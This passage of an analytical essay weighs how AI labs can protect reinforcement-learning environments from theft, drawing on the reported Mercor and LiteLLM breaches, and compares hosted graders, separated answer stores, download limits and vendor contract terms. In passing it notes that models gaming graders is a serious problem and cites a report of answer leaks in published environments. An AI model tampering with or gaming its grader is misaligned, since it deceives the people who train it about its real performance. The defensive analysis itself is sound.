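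Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, had moved to contain the incident and had outside investigators at work. Mercor did not answer specific questions about the claims of Lapsus$, an extortion gang that said it had taken as much as four terabytes, including source code and database records. The samples that Lapsus$ published appeared to include Slack data, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Reports that the thieves also got datasets and details of secret projects belonging to Mercor's customers were unconfirmed.

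Court filings and the hackers' own claims, as relayed by The Next Web, divide the four terabytes into 939 GB of platform source code, a 211 GB user database and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. None is described as a store of environments, though the source code could contain some. Its size doesn't indicate how many, because 939 GB could hold the images for about 780 tasks like SWE-bench Verified's or for tens of thousands like SWE-smith's.

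Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely after the breach, while OpenAI investigated and kept its projects going. Anthropic had made no public comment by early April, and Google was reportedly assessing the extent of the breach. In July, 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, reported that Meta's pause was still in force. Mercor's first-half revenue had nevertheless grown 70% to $614 million, about 91% of it from model developers. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers that month. *AI makes 2 Indian-origin founders world’s youngest self-made billionaires worth ₹40,000 crore*, published by Mint, reports that Mercor later raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation. Most of its customers evidently thought the damage was tolerable, or had no good alternative.

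Later findings concern the LiteLLM attack more than Mercor. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) adds that the malicious versions may have exposed credentials from hundreds of thousands of automated systems that build and test software. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reported in August that victims' data had leaked online. There appears to be no public forensic account of which files belonging to Mercor's customers the thieves obtained.

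#### Would it help a competitor?

Outsiders lack almost every input to the formula, including how many environments the thieves took, if any, and what kinds. The share that would run is probably high, because Mercor builds products for several customers, but some environments could fail if they need a customer's own judge model or internal tools that weren't in Mercor's systems. The share that would teach a model something depends on which competitor gets the files.

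A competitor may not need the stolen copy if it can buy environments from the vendor. ChinaTalk reports that data it reviewed show Mercor selling software-engineering environments to Alibaba. In *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, Куликова cites a Forbes report in which Mercor's chief executive confirmed that the company has Chinese customers. He put them at under 1% of revenue and denied helping them copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Forbes had earlier put the share at 2% for the second quarter, according to ChinaTalk. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans an Asian office, partly to win more Chinese model developers. None of these reports connects the sales to the breach, but they mean that a thief would gain most from the exclusive material and would save little more than the purchase price on the rest.

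The thieves may also have taken documents, which are useful without being run. The Next Web suggests that the breach could have exposed how labs select data, instruct annotators and plan training, and argues that such methods are harder for a competitor to replicate than a dataset. The formula would count grading guidelines as zero tasks, but a rival could quickly read them and write better tasks. If the breach did serious harm, I suspect it was through material like this, although nobody has shown that the thieves have it.

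### Hosting graders and services

An owner can reduce what a thief gets by deciding where each part of a task is stored. The table applies three such choices to the invented suite, and its assumptions are as rough as the earlier ones:

| Protection | Assumed effect on a thief | Suite that runs and grades alike |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 73% |
| Host the graders of 2,000 container tasks | These tasks fall to the internal-service shares | 58% |
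| Host the server side of all 1,500 clones | Same | 67% |
| Keep a thief from the images of 1,000 other container tasks, built from private code | None of them runs | 65% |
| All three | | 45% |

With a hosted grader, the sandbox sends the model's final files to a separate service, which runs the tests or the judge and returns only the reward. A thief who copies the task folders gets the problems but no way to score them. Hosting also prevents the model from tampering with the grader. Barber and Denain's interviewees considered grader gaming by models the most serious quality problem, so an owner might want a separate grader even if theft were not a concern.

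This slows down the owner's researchers. Every attempt has to wait for the grading service, and an outage can stop training. A researcher who could once edit a test file and rerun a task in a minute now has to deploy a new version of the service, and someone has to keep the old versions so that past results stay comparable. Stricter security caused OpenAI expense and delays, which suggests that the total burden could be large.

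Hosting also protects some tasks much better than others. It would do very little for the Django task, because Django's tests are public. The best candidates for hosting are the parts that are hardest to replace, such as a privately trained judge or a private search collection.

### Separating answers and limiting image downloads

Storing the reference solutions, baseline scores and lists of faulty tasks separately from the tasks makes a rival use more rollouts and engineers' time to find out which part of a stolen suite works, but it doesn't change how much of the suite works.

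Tasks can also include their answers by accident. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, say that two thirds of the environments Xiaomi published with MiMo-V2.6 had leaks in their Git logs, the records of past changes to the code. They don't explain how they counted, and they are raising support for an auditing project. Removing such leaks also helps the owner's training.

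Keeping the two stores separate adds a step for researchers whenever a task malfunctions, because diagnosing the problem usually requires the task, its solution and its past scores together. An owner can reduce this extra work by letting the automated checks read both stores and giving people access to one task at a time.

Notes about the suite need similar care. In October 2026, the startup Cathedral got into Anthropic's internal network in under 12 hours through a bug bounty programme. TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi* reports that the team reached Slack messages and meeting transcripts, but not the source code of Anthropic's models. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Engineers probably discuss broken tasks and surprising scores in such channels, so restricting access to the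 baseline scores protects them less if the same numbers are in chat.

Images are easier to guard because they are large. Sandboxes need to fetch thousands of them, but a person debugging a task needs only a few. With a limit of 20 downloads a day per employee, copying 5,000 images through one account would take 250 days. The limit does little to stop a thief who has the sandbox platform's own credentials, so those should work only from inside the training network. The malicious LiteLLM versions were collecting this type of credential.

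The limit delays researchers who want to run a large evaluation on another cluster, so they would need a quick way to get an exception. It also doesn't protect the bug reports and tests, which are too small to stand out and are most of what a rival needs when the code is public.

### Terms for vendors

A lab's own controls don't cover the copies its vendors hold. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) cites an industry count in which four American companies have more than 75% of the market for AI training data, so a break-in at one vendor can expose several labs.

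The most effective contract term is probably one that limits how much of the environment the vendor receives. seanzcai's *An AI Bubble is a human data problem* describes labs that keep their own environments and have vendors supply parts made to the lab's specification. A thief who broke into such a vendor would get the parts without the system they fit into. But the lab's researchers would have to assemble and test the parts, and the vendor would find fewer faults because it couldn't run the finished task.

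Contracts can also require a vendor to store each customer's work separately, delete it after delivery and report break-ins quickly. But a vendor can't repair a faulty task it has deleted. A lab that wants fixes for six months after delivery has to either let the vendor keep the tasks for that long and risk their theft, or send back each task that needs fixing.

LiteLLM's second break-in shows why contract terms on credentials should be specific. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the project accidentally published a master key in May, noticed and removed the file, but never revoked the key. In October an attacker used the key to spread another malicious version, which was downloaded about 49,000 times in the roughly two hours it was available. A contract could require vendors to replace any exposed key within a day. It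 could also forbid them to install a new release of an outside library until it is a week old, which would have avoided both malicious releases. This wait would also delay security fixes, so urgent ones would need an exception.

American rules add little protection at present. Dagher points out that the Justice Department's limits on selling bulk data to China cover personal data and expressly leave out trade secrets that don't relate to an individual. He proposes extending the limits to AI training data, banning direct sales to listed Chinese developers and requiring vendors to check who their other customers are and what those customers will train. Such a rule would cover sales but not break-ins, and it could make theft more attractive. A Chinese lab that can buy a vendor's environments saves little more than the price by stealing them, but under a ban, theft might be its only way to get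 them.
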